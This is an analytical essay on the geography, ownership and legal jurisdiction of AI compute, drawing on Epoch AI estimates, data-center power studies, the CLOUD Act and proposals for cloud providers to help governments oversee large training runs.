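Providers keep the number of chips in each region secret, and the zone lookup described in AWS's *Find an Amazon EC2 instance type* returns only the names of machine types. Companies sometimes announce company-wide figures. AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, said in December 2026 that the company had the world's largest fleet of Nvidia GPUs and would add 2 million within two years (Haranas, 2026, *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote*). But such figures don't show how many chips are in a given region, such as the number of B300s in São Paulo.

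### When customers do not know where a model ran

Many customers never choose a zone or a chip, because they rent access to a finished model instead of a machine. The provider's software picks a region with free capacity for each request. Providers often let the customer limit the choice to a single region or a group of regions, such as those in the EU. Allowing more regions makes a request less likely to have to wait, but the customer may then not know which country it was processed in.

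Li and Du (2026) point out in *HACO* that, for this reason, two identical requests may run in different physical locations. They propose a system that sends the same request to several models or locations at once and keeps the result from the highest-ranked one that succeeds, so a single request can run in more than one country. They tested it in a simulated network, so the experiment does not measure how commercial services route traffic.

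Large customers can also route their workloads themselves. *Avatar V* (HeyGen Research, 2026) describes a video generator that runs on more than 5,000 GPUs under one scheduling system spanning several clouds. Each provider may then see only the work that runs on its own machines.

Routing still depends on the destination having the right chips, which researchers sometimes ignore. Shi, Shen and Ding (2026), in *Beyond Energy*, compared the environmental impact of running models in 46 locations and assumed that every chip they tested was available in all of them. They compared six of these locations in detail for one large model running on H100s. Energy use was lowest in Melbourne, carbon emissions in Los Angeles, water impact in Kuala Lumpur and biodiversity impact in Frankfurt. Google lists H100s in Frankfurt but not in the other three cities, and AWS lists them in none of the four.

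The catalogues can narrow down where a request ran even if the provider does not disclose the location. If a model needed GB300s and ran on machines from Google's July 2026 list, it ran in Iowa, Ohio or Virginia. This inference fails if Google used capacity that it does not list, as it apparently could with its Rubin systems that month.

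## Estimates of how many chips there are, who owns them and where they run

Cloud companies keep their chip numbers secret, but the companies that sell the chips publish their revenue. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates, largely from that revenue, that chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million Nvidia H100s by the end of 2025. Sales records also give some idea of who bought the chips, but they do not show where the chips went, so researchers who study location use power capacity, permits and satellite images.

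### How Epoch AI assigns chips to owners

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* dataset breaks down the world's accelerators by owner. It converts each chip into H100-equivalents by its peak 8-bit speed, so one of Google's seventh-generation TPUs counts as about 2.3 H100s.

Some chips are easy to assign. Epoch credits TPUs to Google, Trainium chips to Amazon, and Huawei's chips to Chinese customers as a group. Nvidia is harder, because its chips provide most of the world's AI compute and it has many customers, some of whom buy through server manufacturers. For the hyperscalers, Epoch AI works roughly as follows:

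1. It takes the hyperscalers' combined share from Nvidia's own statements. For most of 2025, Nvidia said that "large cloud service providers" brought in about half of its data-center revenue. Epoch assumes that this means Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle but not Meta, which has no cloud business.
2. It splits that share among the companies using analysts' estimates. Bloomberg's analysts attributed 19% of Nvidia's total revenue to Microsoft and 9.3% to Meta. Data centers brought in about 88% of Nvidia's revenue at the time, so after averaging with another firm's estimates, Epoch gets 21% of data-center revenue for Microsoft and 11% for Meta.
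3. It compares the result with each company's capital spending. If Meta's share had stayed at 11% in 2025, Nvidia chips would have made up a shrinking part of Meta's spending during an AI building boom. Epoch considered this unlikely and raised Meta's share to about 13%.
4. It adjusts the other shares until they agree with Nvidia's statements. Amazon and Google end up with about 9% each, and Oracle with 7% to 8%.
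5. It applies these shares to the number of chips Nvidia sold, leaving out the versions made for China. A small correction allows for the lower prices that the largest buyers pay.

Epoch runs the calculation many times with random values for the uncertain inputs, then reports the median and a range. Its estimate of the hyperscalers' combined share of Nvidia's sales is more reliable than its estimate of the split among them, because the split depends on analysts' estimates that mostly date from 2024. One of the few independent checks is Meta's statement in January 2024 that it planned to buy 340,000 GPUs of the H100's generation that year, about 12.5% of Epoch's estimate of total sales. That share is close to the analysts' figure, but Meta never confirmed that it carried out the plan.

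Epoch uses other methods for some owners. For xAI, the AI developer now part of SpaceX, it relies on data center capacity. For China, it uses Nvidia's disclosures, including reported revenue from chips designed to comply with US export controls. It does not count smuggled chips, so its figure for China is probably too low.

### Who owned the compute at the end of 2025

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. This is more than their share of Nvidia's sales because Google and Amazon also own many chips they designed themselves.

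Google owned about a quarter of the total, or roughly 5 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI attributes Google's lead over the other companies to its TPUs, which probably made up about three-quarters of its compute. Google accounted for about 9% of Nvidia's data-center sales in 2025. At that share, it would have fewer than 2 million H100-equivalents from Nvidia even if Nvidia had made all the world's accelerators. Meta, which relies mostly on Nvidia, owned about 2.3 million.

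The hyperscalers' share may not keep rising. In the quarter ending in January 2026, Nvidia's growth came mainly from other customers, and the five companies' share of its data-center revenue fell to slightly over half. Earlier in 2025, the cloud companies had accounted for about half, not counting Meta.

These figures are for chips sold, some of which were not yet running. Nvidia may record a sale when it delivers chips to a server manufacturer, and the final buyer then needs weeks or months to install them. About 16 million H100-equivalents were operating at the end of 2025 if the delay was three months, and closer to 12 million if it was six.

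Epoch also lists the technology company that controls the chips as their owner, even where outside investors own part of the data center. This suits compute governance better than a strict legal definition of ownership would, because a regulator usually wants to know who controls the chips.

### Who uses it

OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the largest AI developers, own very little of the hardware they run on, so Epoch AI's ownership figures attribute those chips to cloud companies. Epoch's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) added estimates of how much compute five developers were using for research, training and inference at the end of 2025.

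| Developer | H100-equivalents in use | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The evidence is best for OpenAI, the only one of the five that has published its power capacity over several years. It had 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch converts these figures into H100-equivalents using the specifications of the chips OpenAI probably had. The total excludes the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers, which might add about 25%.

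The ranges for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide because Google and Meta also use their chips for many other things. Google says about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business. Outside estimates from mid-2025 suggested that Meta used about half of its compute to choose the posts and advertisements people see.

The five medians add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or 38% of the total if 16 million were operating. Most of the world's AI compute was therefore used for other purposes, such as recommending content or running smaller companies' models. A rule that applied only to the leading developers would not cover that compute. Regulating chip owners would cover more, but it would reach OpenAI and Anthropic mainly through their suppliers.

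The distinction between AI developers and cloud providers is also becoming less clear. SpaceX built the Colossus 1 data center in Memphis for its own models, but in 2026 it agreed to rent the whole site to Anthropic, a direct competitor. It also rents compute to Google.

### Locating AI data centers by their power

Who owns a chip does not determine where it runs, because the American hyperscalers have many data centers abroad. The most detailed public attempt to locate AI compute is a study of greenhouse gas emissions, *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (Xie, Bistline and colleagues, November 2026). It inventories 9,946 data centers using the public records of operators, governments and utilities.

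Few of those records mention whether a data center does AI work. The researchers found direct evidence of AI work, such as AI hardware or buildings designed for AI, at 181 sites. They then trained a statistical model to recognize the physical features these sites share, including high power capacity, densely packed racks and liquid cooling, and used it to find other likely AI sites.

For borderline cases, they repeated the classification 5,000 times with small random changes. A site that was classified as AI-oriented in 40% of the runs, for example, adds 40% of its power capacity to the total. If an operator had not published a site's capacity, they estimated it from the number of racks, the floor area or, if neither was available, the number of chips.

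AI-oriented capacity worldwide was an estimated 13.8 gigawatts in 2024. The US had 9.2 gigawatts, or 67%, with the most in Texas (1.9), Virginia (1.8) and Tennessee (1.1).

Only part of those 13.8 gigawatts goes to accelerators. The study includes data centers that do both AI and other work, and it weights each site by how likely it is to be AI-oriented, not by how much of its electricity AI uses. The sites also ran well below capacity, using 57.2 terawatt-hours during the year, an average of about 6.5 gigawatts.

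The inventory is probably least complete for China, because it relies entirely on what operators and governments publish. The study does not treat a lack of evidence as proof that a site does no AI work, but a site with no published details adds nothing to a country's total.

Xie and colleagues project 48.5 gigawatts for 2030, based on published construction plans and allowing for some projects to be late or fail. The US share would rise to 73%, or 35.3 gigawatts. China would be second with 2.5 gigawatts and the United Kingdom third with 1.4. Texas alone would have 12.1 gigawatts, nearly as much as the world had in 2024.

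The projected increase in the US share depends on plans for the four largest campuses, two in Texas and one each in Louisiana and Pennsylvania, which together account for 10.1 gigawatts. Without them, the US share in 2030 would be about 66%, slightly lower than in 2024.

*Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, April 2026) gives a different list of the leading places where companies build data centers. The researchers, one of whom works at Meta, used language models to search corporate reports, policy documents and news for the plans of Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle.

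Fewer than ten US states and countries account for nearly two-thirds of the projected electricity demand in 2030, led by Oregon, Virginia, Iowa, Texas and Ireland with more than 15 terawatt-hours each. In Ireland, data centers could use almost half of the electricity the country generates. Their headline result, that North America, Europe and the Asia-Pacific will have more than 90% of these companies' projected AI compute, is less informative because those three areas contain most of the world's economy.

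Only Texas and Virginia are among the leaders in both studies. Tennessee is missing from the second list, probably because its largest AI sites belong to SpaceX, which is not one of the six companies. Oregon, Iowa and Ireland may rank higher because Chen and colleagues include the companies' ordinary cloud data centers. Chen and colleagues estimate that the six companies used about 118 terawatt-hours in 2024, twice what Xie and colleagues found for all AI-oriented sites worldwide.

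### The largest sites

Epoch AI also studies individual large AI data centers. It finds them through news, company announcements, social media and satellite images, then estimates their power and compute from the images, permits and company disclosures. It counts neighboring buildings as one data center if they share an owner or operator and are generally within 10 km of each other.

Cottier (2026) reports that the record for computing capacity in a single data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The table shows the capacity that Epoch AI projected in June 2026 for five of the largest sites, on dates between June and November.

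| Site | Owner of the chips | Users | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceX | SpaceX, Anthropic, Cursor | 1.1 million |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | OpenAI | 1.0 million |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | Meta | 1.0 million |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | Anthropic | 820,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | Microsoft, OpenAI | 740,000 |

Three of the five serve a single company, and the other two serve only two or three. Ordinary cloud customers cannot select any of them. Anthropic, for example, uses Amazon's very large stock of Trainium chips in Indiana.

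The ranking changes if power is the measure. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) put New Carlisle first with about 1,037 megawatts for computing equipment, ahead of Colossus 2 with 946 and Abilene with 824, although New Carlisle does less computing than Colossus 2.

Epoch's list is much better evidence about individual sites than about countries. According to Cottier, it covered only 26% of the world's AI compute in March 2026. The sites on the June list had about 7 million H100-equivalents in place by early that month, more than 90% of them in the US. The US share of the world's AI compute is almost certainly lower, because Epoch searches news and permits, which makes American sites easier to find. The June list included only one site in China, and Epoch had added at least three more there by November.

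The largest foreign site on the June list is a data center in Nusajaya, Malaysia, near Singapore, run by the company DayOne. It had about 280,000 H100-equivalents in January 2026. Epoch did not identify the owner or users of its chips. A much larger site, planned by the Emirati company G42 for OpenAI, is under construction in the United Arab Emirates and could reach 2 million H100-equivalents by 2028.

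### Huawei's Horinger site and Colossus 2

Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is probably one of China's largest AI data centers. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates its capacity from satellite images. The campus has three zones with nearly identical buildings but different cooling equipment. One zone has so few cooling towers that it probably contains no powerful AI chips. In the other two zones, four finished buildings have many more. The type, size and number of cooling units suggest that these buildings could support 286 megawatts of computing equipment.

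Cottier and Bye also used the images to judge which buildings were running. They looked for water vapor above the cooling towers and for colored "ghosts" around the fans, which indicate that the blades are turning. They concluded that three of the four buildings were in use and that the fourth would probably start by December 2026. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates the power available to the three working buildings at 170 megawatts, after allowing for racks that are still empty.

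To estimate the number of chips, Cottier and Bye assumed that each building holds the chip models Huawei was selling about four months before it opened. This gives about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips, each equivalent to roughly 0.76 of an H100, and 8,000 of the weaker 910B. Together they are equivalent to about 81,000 H100s, or 7% of Colossus 2. The 90% range is 36,000 to 141,000, and the top of that range is about an eighth of Colossus 2. Epoch expects Horinger to reach 141,000 in early 2028.

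The gap is smaller when measured by power. Horinger's 170 megawatts are 18% of Colossus 2's 946, so the American site gets about two and a half times as much computing from each megawatt. China has plenty of electricity, but US export controls leave it with fewer and less efficient chips. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia.

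Horinger is only one site and may not be China's largest. Cottier and Bye think that two others, Huawei's own site in Wuhu and one run by VNET in Ulanqab, may match or slightly exceed it. Epoch's June list put Alibaba's site in Zhangbei at about 130,000 H100-equivalents, well above the later estimate for Horinger, but Cottier and Bye do not name it among the sites that might match Horinger, so estimates for Chinese sites are evidently still unsettled. None of these sites comes close to the five American sites in the table.

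### Why estimates of the US share differ

Estimates of the US share of the world's AI compute depend partly on which data centers they include. All data centers used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, according to an International Energy Agency figure that Chen and colleagues cite. The AI-oriented sites that Xie and colleagues studied used about a seventh of that. A national share based on all data centers therefore mostly reflects older services such as web hosting and streaming, which companies have traditionally run close to their users around the world. The US share should be higher if only AI sites are counted.

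Estimates based on power treat a megawatt at Horinger as equal to a megawatt at Colossus 2, although the one at Horinger does far less computing. If Horinger is typical of sites with Chinese chips, these estimates make China look closer to the US in computing capacity than it is.

Epoch's 71% figure for the hyperscalers measures who owns the chips, not where they are. It can be mistaken for a US share because all five companies are American, but some of their chips are abroad, and many of the chips in the US belong to other companies, such as CoreWeave and SpaceX.

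The table below compares the two countries' shares of regions with their shares of capacity. The region shares come from the Oxford researchers' 2025 census and the supercomputer shares from *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. The other figures come from Xie and colleagues.

| What is counted | Date | US | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud regions with accelerators | End of 2024 | 20% | 17% |
| Electricity used by AI-oriented data centers | 2024 | 66% | Under 13% |
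| Performance of AI supercomputers | March 2025 | 75% | 15% |
| Power capacity of AI-oriented data centers | 2030 (projected) | 73% | 5% |

The US has about two-thirds to three-quarters of the capacity in every row except the first. The estimates for China vary more, partly because its sites are harder to find. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the American advantage over China at about nine to one, compared with five to one in the supercomputer data. In October 2023, by contrast, China had more cloud regions with GPUs than the US.

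Counts of cloud regions ignore how many chips each region has. They also leave out sites that do not rent to the public, so the American total excludes Colossus 2, Abilene, Prometheus and New Carlisle. In June, Epoch projected that those four sites would together have nearly 4 million H100-equivalents by November 2026, about a fifth of all the AI computing power that chipmakers had sold worldwide by the end of 2025.

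The same problem affects smaller countries. Neither Google nor AWS lists H100s in Kuala Lumpur, although Malaysia has a site more than three times as powerful as Horinger. The United Arab Emirates was in the Oxford researchers' "Compute Desert" category in 2023. If G42's site there serves only OpenAI, it will not change the country's region count. That count would still be more relevant to a local startup that wants to rent a chip.

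## Which governments have legal reach over a data center

An Amazon data center in Malaysia is subject to Malaysian law because of its location, and to US law because Amazon is an American company. Similarly, in most cloud regions with accelerators outside the US and China, the local government has authority over the building and a foreign government has authority over the company that runs it.

### Territory and nationality

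International law recognizes several grounds on which a state may claim jurisdiction, or legal authority, over an activity, and two of them matter most for data centers. The territorial principle gives a state jurisdiction over what happens on its territory and over conduct elsewhere that has substantial effects there. The nationality principle gives it jurisdiction over its own citizens and companies wherever they act. Richardson and colleagues describe data-center operators as "hooks" that let their home governments claim jurisdiction abroad.

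How much control a legal claim gives a government over a data center abroad depends on the government's power to enforce it, the company's cooperation and any agreements with the host country. The US, for example, cannot inspect the Amazon site in Malaysia or cut its power, but it can punish Amazon at home, and Amazon can remotely change what its machines there do.

The two governments' demands can conflict. For example, the home government may order the company to hand over a customer's records while the host country's privacy law forbids it to release them, so the company has to break one law or the other.

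### The CLOUD Act

The U.S. Congress' *CLOUD Act* (2018) already gives the US legal reach through the operator. It requires providers to disclose data in their "possession, custody, or control" wherever they store it. The act grew out of a drug investigation in which the government served Microsoft with a warrant for data on a server in Ireland. In July 2016 a federal appeals court ruled that the law behind the warrant did not cover data stored abroad. Some other providers then refused to produce foreign-stored data, even in cases about crimes in the US involving American citizens. Congress passed the act before the Supreme Court could settle the question.

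The duty applies to companies that sell storage or processing to the public, so it covers clouds that rent out accelerators. It covers both records about customers and the contents of their files. A cluster that a company built only for its own models seems to fall outside this provision, though US authorities can seek information from an American company in other ways.

The US Department of Justice's *Promoting Public Safety, Privacy, and the Rule of Law Around the World* (2019) lists 16 other countries that claim this power, including Brazil, France and Ireland. More than 60 countries have joined a cybercrime treaty that requires members to have it. The US can use it on more of the world's large cloud companies than other countries can. China has a comparable law, the National Intelligence Law, which obliges Chinese companies to cooperate with state intelligence work, including abroad (Huynh,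 2026, *Which 'AI Sovereignty' Are You Buying?*).

The CLOUD Act also lets a provider object to some orders that conflict with foreign law. The provider has 14 days to ask a US court to cancel or narrow an order for the contents of a customer's communications. It must reasonably believe that the customer is neither a "US person" (such as a citizen or permanent resident) nor living in the US, and that obeying would risk breaking the law of a country that has a CLOUD Act agreement with the US. The court then weighs both countries' interests, the penalties the provider faces and whether investigators could get the information another way. If the country has no agreement, the Act gives the provider no specific right to object, but courts can still consider the conflict under older case law.

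These safeguards don't amount to a guarantee. At a French Senate hearing in June 2025, Microsoft France's legal director said under oath that he could not guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to US authorities without French consent, according to an account quoted by the UK's House of Lords Library.

The CLOUD Act is a limited model for AI oversight because it concerns data for investigations and does not authorize the government to stop a training run or cap how much compute a customer rents. A government needs other powers for that. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its two newest models. The ban included foreigners living in the US and Anthropic's non-citizen employees, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic disabled the models for everyone, and Amazon's cloud business said Anthropic had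 asked it to withdraw them for "all users in all regions", as The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* reported. The order took effect on June 12, and the Commerce Department ended it on June 30, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). Although the order was addressed to a developer rather than a data-center operator, it cut off customers in other countries whose governments had no say.

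### Who operates data centers outside the US

How far the US could extend such orders depends on how many foreign data centers American companies run. To find out, Richardson and colleagues compiled a list of 775 data-center projects in 123 countries outside the US. In 2024 they asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, whether each of 193 countries had any "sovereign compute projects", such as data centers, supercomputers or partnerships with large companies. When this produced no clear result, they searched Google and industry databases. They checked every entry by hand and recorded nothing directly from the AI summaries.

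They counted well-known providers such as Amazon, Huawei and OVH as operators by default, unless a manual check found that they had supplied only money or hardware. The default list also includes Equinix, which mainly rents space to companies that bring their own servers. A US operator of that kind gives the US a weaker hold over the chips than an American cloud company does.

Few projects publish their number of chips, so the researchers used investment as a stand-in for computing capacity. Without this weighting, a small server room would count as much as a campus worth billions. The dataset covers $360 billion of existing and planned investment.

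| Operator | Projects | Investment | AI projects | AI investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US company | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese company | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| Domestic company elsewhere | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Other foreign company | 12% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

American companies ran fewer than a fifth of the projects but 48% by value, so their projects were evidently larger than average. Another 36% of the investment was in projects with no identified operator, many of which were still being planned and had not announced one. The US share of all investment would be about 75% if the unidentified operators are like the known ones, and 48% if none of them is American.

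Richardson and colleagues also put the foreign-operated share of investment at about 53%. They seem to have counted all American and Chinese operators, including Chinese companies working in China. Excluding the Chinese companies' projects in China, but keeping those abroad (about 1% of the total), lowers the share to 49%.

Spending is a rough measure of capacity, because large buyers get discounts and construction costs differ between countries. Some of the planned spending may never pay for chips, since 12% of the projects had reported delays, cancellations or similar trouble. Companies that publicize their spending are also overrepresented, which probably makes China's share too low. The data end in the third quarter of 2024, before most of the current building boom.

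The researchers used these results to estimate how much of the world's compute the US could claim jurisdiction over. They took an industry estimate that 54% of capacity is in the US and added the American-operated share of the rest:

0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48) ≈ 76%

With the 56% figure for AI investment, the result is 80%. This calculation is inconsistent because its 54% covers large data centers of all kinds, not just those for AI, but other data give a similar result. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* put 75% of AI supercomputer performance in the US and 15% in China in March 2025. If American companies operated none of the machines in China and 56% of those elsewhere, the US could claim legal reach over about 81% of the total. That share would range from 75% to 85%, depending on how many of the machines elsewhere they operated. Most of this reach comes from machines on US territory, and American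 operations abroad add only a few percentage points.

In a comparison limited to American and Chinese operators, all the investment was American in 26 countries and Chinese in eight. American companies were common in the Americas, Europe and parts of the Middle East. Chinese companies were mostly in Africa, in countries such as Ghana, Senegal and Zambia, and in South Asia, including Bangladesh. Only Chile, Kenya, Namibia, Norway and Saudi Arabia had both. The American share was larger in all of these except Namibia, where the two were equal.

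### Clouds and chips by nationality

The 2025 Oxford census measured the same thing for the public cloud. Hawkins and colleagues distinguish three levels of "compute sovereignty": whether the data centers are in the country, whether domestic companies own them, and whether domestic companies supply their chips.

American companies operated 87 of the 132 cloud regions with accelerators, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six. American companies ran 63 of theirs outside the US, and Chinese companies ran 19 of theirs outside China, according to the New York Times article in the NZ Herald. The US and China hosted 48 of the regions. American or Chinese companies operated at least 78 of the 84 elsewhere, since European companies had only six in total.

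These results exaggerate the duopoly somewhat, because the census left out small local providers. To pass the researchers' strictest test of operation, a country must have data centers on its own soil run by a domestic company. ITPro reported that the US, China and "a handful of European countries" passed.

At the third level, the US has an even stronger position. Nvidia made most of the chips in the census, and those in 16 of the 19 regions that Chinese companies ran abroad. Richardson and colleagues found American-designed GPUs in every AI project whose chips they could identify. A country can therefore depend on both China and the US within a single data center, when a Chinese company operates it with American chips.

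The US can use export controls to stop Nvidia from selling a chip, but Nvidia has much less influence over the chip once it is in someone else's data center. At that point, a government can do more through the cloud operator, which deals with its customers for as long as they rent.

### What each government can do

The US has the widest range of options. It could require American operators to keep records of their largest customers at home and abroad, check developers' statements about training runs, or cut off a customer that breaks the rules. Richardson and colleagues expect that it would have to negotiate with host governments to do this abroad, as it has under the CLOUD Act. The US would have to rely on export controls or diplomacy for projects in some important places, including countries such as India, South Korea, Taiwan and South Africa, where the researchers found more than $10 billion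 in projects with no identifiable American or Chinese operator. China has a similar combination of powers on a smaller scale, mostly at home.

Most host countries share authority over data centers with a foreign government. The host can shut a site down, and the operator's home government can order the company to do so, but neither can ensure on its own that the site keeps running. The UK is an extreme example. It hosts about 4% of the world's AI compute but has sovereign control over only about 0.1%, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026). Foreign cloud companies run most of the rest through a "control plane", the software that manages the machines and customers' access to them. If these companies or their governments blocked access, the servers in Britain could become unusable.

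Shared authority over a data center may be enough to enforce a safety rule that forbids an activity, because the host government needs only the power to stop that activity. But shared authority is a poor basis for guaranteeing compute to hospitals or the army.

Malaysia has chosen to host both Amazon and Alibaba. This exposes data in the country to American and Chinese law, but also gives Malaysia an alternative if either government threatens to cut it off, as Huynh points out. The alternative is less useful if both clouds depend on American chips.

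Countries with no accelerators, called the "Compute Desert" in the first Oxford census, have no direct authority over the data centers where developers train AI models unless one of their own companies runs chips abroad. They can still regulate AI products sold to their residents. Their own developers also depend on foreign sites. Qhala, a Kenyan startup building a language model for African languages, rents chips outside Africa. Its staff do much of their work in the morning, when most American programmers are asleep and connections are faster.

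### A tool for safety rules and a source of dependence

This distribution of authority is convenient for anyone who wants rules on dangerous AI, because two governments could cover nearly all the regions without a worldwide treaty. American and Chinese companies operated 126 of the 132 regions in the 2025 census. Regulating operators also works for chips that have already been sold. Richardson and colleagues call operators potentially the second most far-reaching US tool for influencing AI abroad, after export controls. They think this tool may become more important as other countries find substitutes for American chips, and suggest that the US encourage its companies to keep operating data centers in strategic locations.

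To a host country, the same facts look like dependence. The World Bank estimates that the US accounts for 87% of the world's cloud computing exports. Political scientists call it "weaponized interdependence" when a state uses networks it dominates to pressure others, and *Weaponized interdependence in a bipolar world* (Lehdonvirta, Wu and Hawkins, 2025) applies the idea to American and Chinese cloud data centers. The legal basis for this authority is not limited to safety, so a government that can order an operator to cut off a dangerous training run can use the same authority in a trade dispute. In July 2026, less than a month after the order to Anthropic, a committee of the UK Parliament warned that the country "may not be able to count even on its allies for access to technologies".

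Governments can reduce this dependence, but few can end it. The EU's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would set four levels of sovereignty and effectively bar non-European providers from the most sensitive work. Huynh expects higher costs and weaker services in the short term. American companies sell "sovereign" clouds that promise more local control, but Stanford HAI, an AI research institute, finds that these often rearrange a customer's dependence. Brookings (2026) recommends "managed interdependence", in which countries work out what they depend on, use several suppliers and make it easy to switch. The Portulans Institute's *Programmable Sovereignty* argues that rules alone are not enough, and that countries should pool some compute in case a foreign supplier ignores the rules.

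A small reserve of this kind seems the most realistic option for a middle-sized country. It could keep essential services running during a dispute, although it would be too small to train a leading model. It would also do little to reduce US legal reach over compute. The same is true of the EU's proposal, since its strictest rules concern sensitive work and would probably leave most commercial training with American operators. The US would lose much more if it used its authority so freely that large commercial customers left too. Some already have a weaker alternative. African policymakers are discussing with Huawei whether to convert existing data centers to include Chinese chips, and Lacina Koné, who heads the intergovernmental body Smart Africa, told the New York Times that Africa would make a deal with "whoever can give access to GPUs".

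## What a cloud provider can see and enforce

A cloud provider knows who rents its chips, how many and for how long. It can often tell from power and network readings whether a customer is training a model or serving one to users, but not what data the model was trained on or what the model can do. It can also cut the customer off. Some researchers therefore want governments to oversee AI developers through their cloud providers.

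### Why researchers want to involve providers

Sastry and colleagues describe three ways a government could use compute. It could gain visibility into AI development, for instance by making cloud companies and developers report how much compute they use for training. It could change the allocation of compute to direct more to beneficial projects or to slow progress. And it could enforce rules, for instance by requiring several parties to approve a risky training run before it starts.

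Heim and colleagues argue that cloud providers are well placed to help governments, which rely mostly on what developers report about themselves. Developers have growing incentives to obscure what they are doing, and providers offer a second source of information. Far fewer companies can host a frontier training run than can run a bank, so a regulator would have only a few to deal with. Those companies could limit their checks to the small number of customers that use enormous amounts of compute.

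Governments already use private companies to check customers and enforce rules. Banks keep records, verify identities and act to stop illicit payments. Airlines check passengers' identities and refuse to board some of them.

### The four proposed roles

Heim and colleagues propose that providers secure AI systems, keep records, verify what customers tell them and enforce rules.

Security is the role providers already perform most fully. They guard the buildings, update the chips' built-in software, run firewalls and keep customers' jobs separate. Customers have to protect their own accounts and data. If both do their part well, a model is probably safe from opportunistic thieves, but almost certainly not from hackers backed by a government. Heim and colleagues therefore suggest stricter security standards for any provider that can host frontier training.

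Record keeping means retaining information that providers mostly collect anyway. If a model later causes harm, investigators could use the records to find out who trained it and where. The provider would usually share the records only in response to a warrant or another legal demand, although a regulator could require automatic reports on very large training runs.

Suppose developers must notify the government before training a model above a certain size, and a customer with thousands of chips says it is training several small models. To verify this, the provider would compare the statement with how the machines behave and ask for an explanation if the two did not match. Occasional spot checks might be enough for low-risk work, while riskier work could justify continuous monitoring.

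To enforce rules, a provider could refuse to supply compute above a threshold until the developer proved that it had notified the government. It could also slow a job, take away some of its chips, stop it, or close the customer's account. Providers can do all of this today because they control the machines. Blocking a particular model is much harder than blocking a customer, because the provider would have to recognize the model.

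Legal powers were less developed than technical ones. When Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024, no US law explicitly required a provider to stop a foreign customer from training a model that someone might later misuse. They recommend that any such law include a way to appeal, which matters because a mistaken shutdown could ruin a training run worth many millions of dollars.

### What a provider can observe

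Heim and colleagues based their account of what providers know on privacy policies, other public information and interviews with companies.

| Information | Examples | Does the provider collect it? | Can a customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer details | Name, billing address, bank card, IP addresses | Yes | Often |
| Billing records | Machine types, hours of use | Yes | Hardly at all |
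| Cluster readings | Power use, traffic between machines | Yes | Partly, but the job becomes less efficient |
| Machine readings | How busy each chip and its memory are | Some providers do | Partly, but the job becomes less efficient |
| Contents of the job | Code, data, training settings | No | Not applicable |

A provider can use billing records to calculate an upper limit on how much computing a customer has done. It multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed and by the time the customer had them. A more realistic estimate uses a lower speed, because chips never run at peak speed for long, and readings from the chips can make the estimate more precise. But the total doesn't show whether the customer did one large training run or ten small ones.

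To tell a large training run from a chatbot service, the provider has to look at how the chips work together. In a large training run, thousands of chips stay busy at a fairly constant rate for weeks. They exchange data with each other in regular patterns and send little to the internet. When chips serve a chatbot, requests arrive and answers leave all the time.

Researchers have trained software to recognize such patterns. In one test that Heim and colleagues describe, it distinguished ten types of AI job with 95% accuracy in a dataset of more than 3,000. It would probably do worse in a commercial cloud, because the researchers had mostly run the jobs themselves on a few kinds of hardware, and no customer was trying to mislead them. Even 95% accuracy may not be enough. A provider that checked 1,000 large jobs would misclassify about 50, and some of those mistakes could lead it to report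 an innocent customer to a regulator. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers ask customers to declare what they are doing, use the software to check the declarations, and have staff follow up on unclear cases.

Without access to the customer's code or data, the provider can't tell some things, such as whether a model was trained on biological sequences or whether the developer ran a required safety test. It sees even less when it rents out "bare metal" machines, on which the customer controls all the software, but the provider still controls the network that connects them.

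### How many chips a 10²⁶ FLOP training run needs

A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second with 16-bit numbers. If it averages 40% of that speed because of delays and communication, then in 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, it performs

10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 3.46 × 10²¹ operations.

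Dividing 10²⁶ by this number gives about 29,000 chips. Heim and colleagues put the figure at around 60,000 H100s running for 90 days at 34% of peak speed, but with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second per chip, those assumptions give about 38,000.

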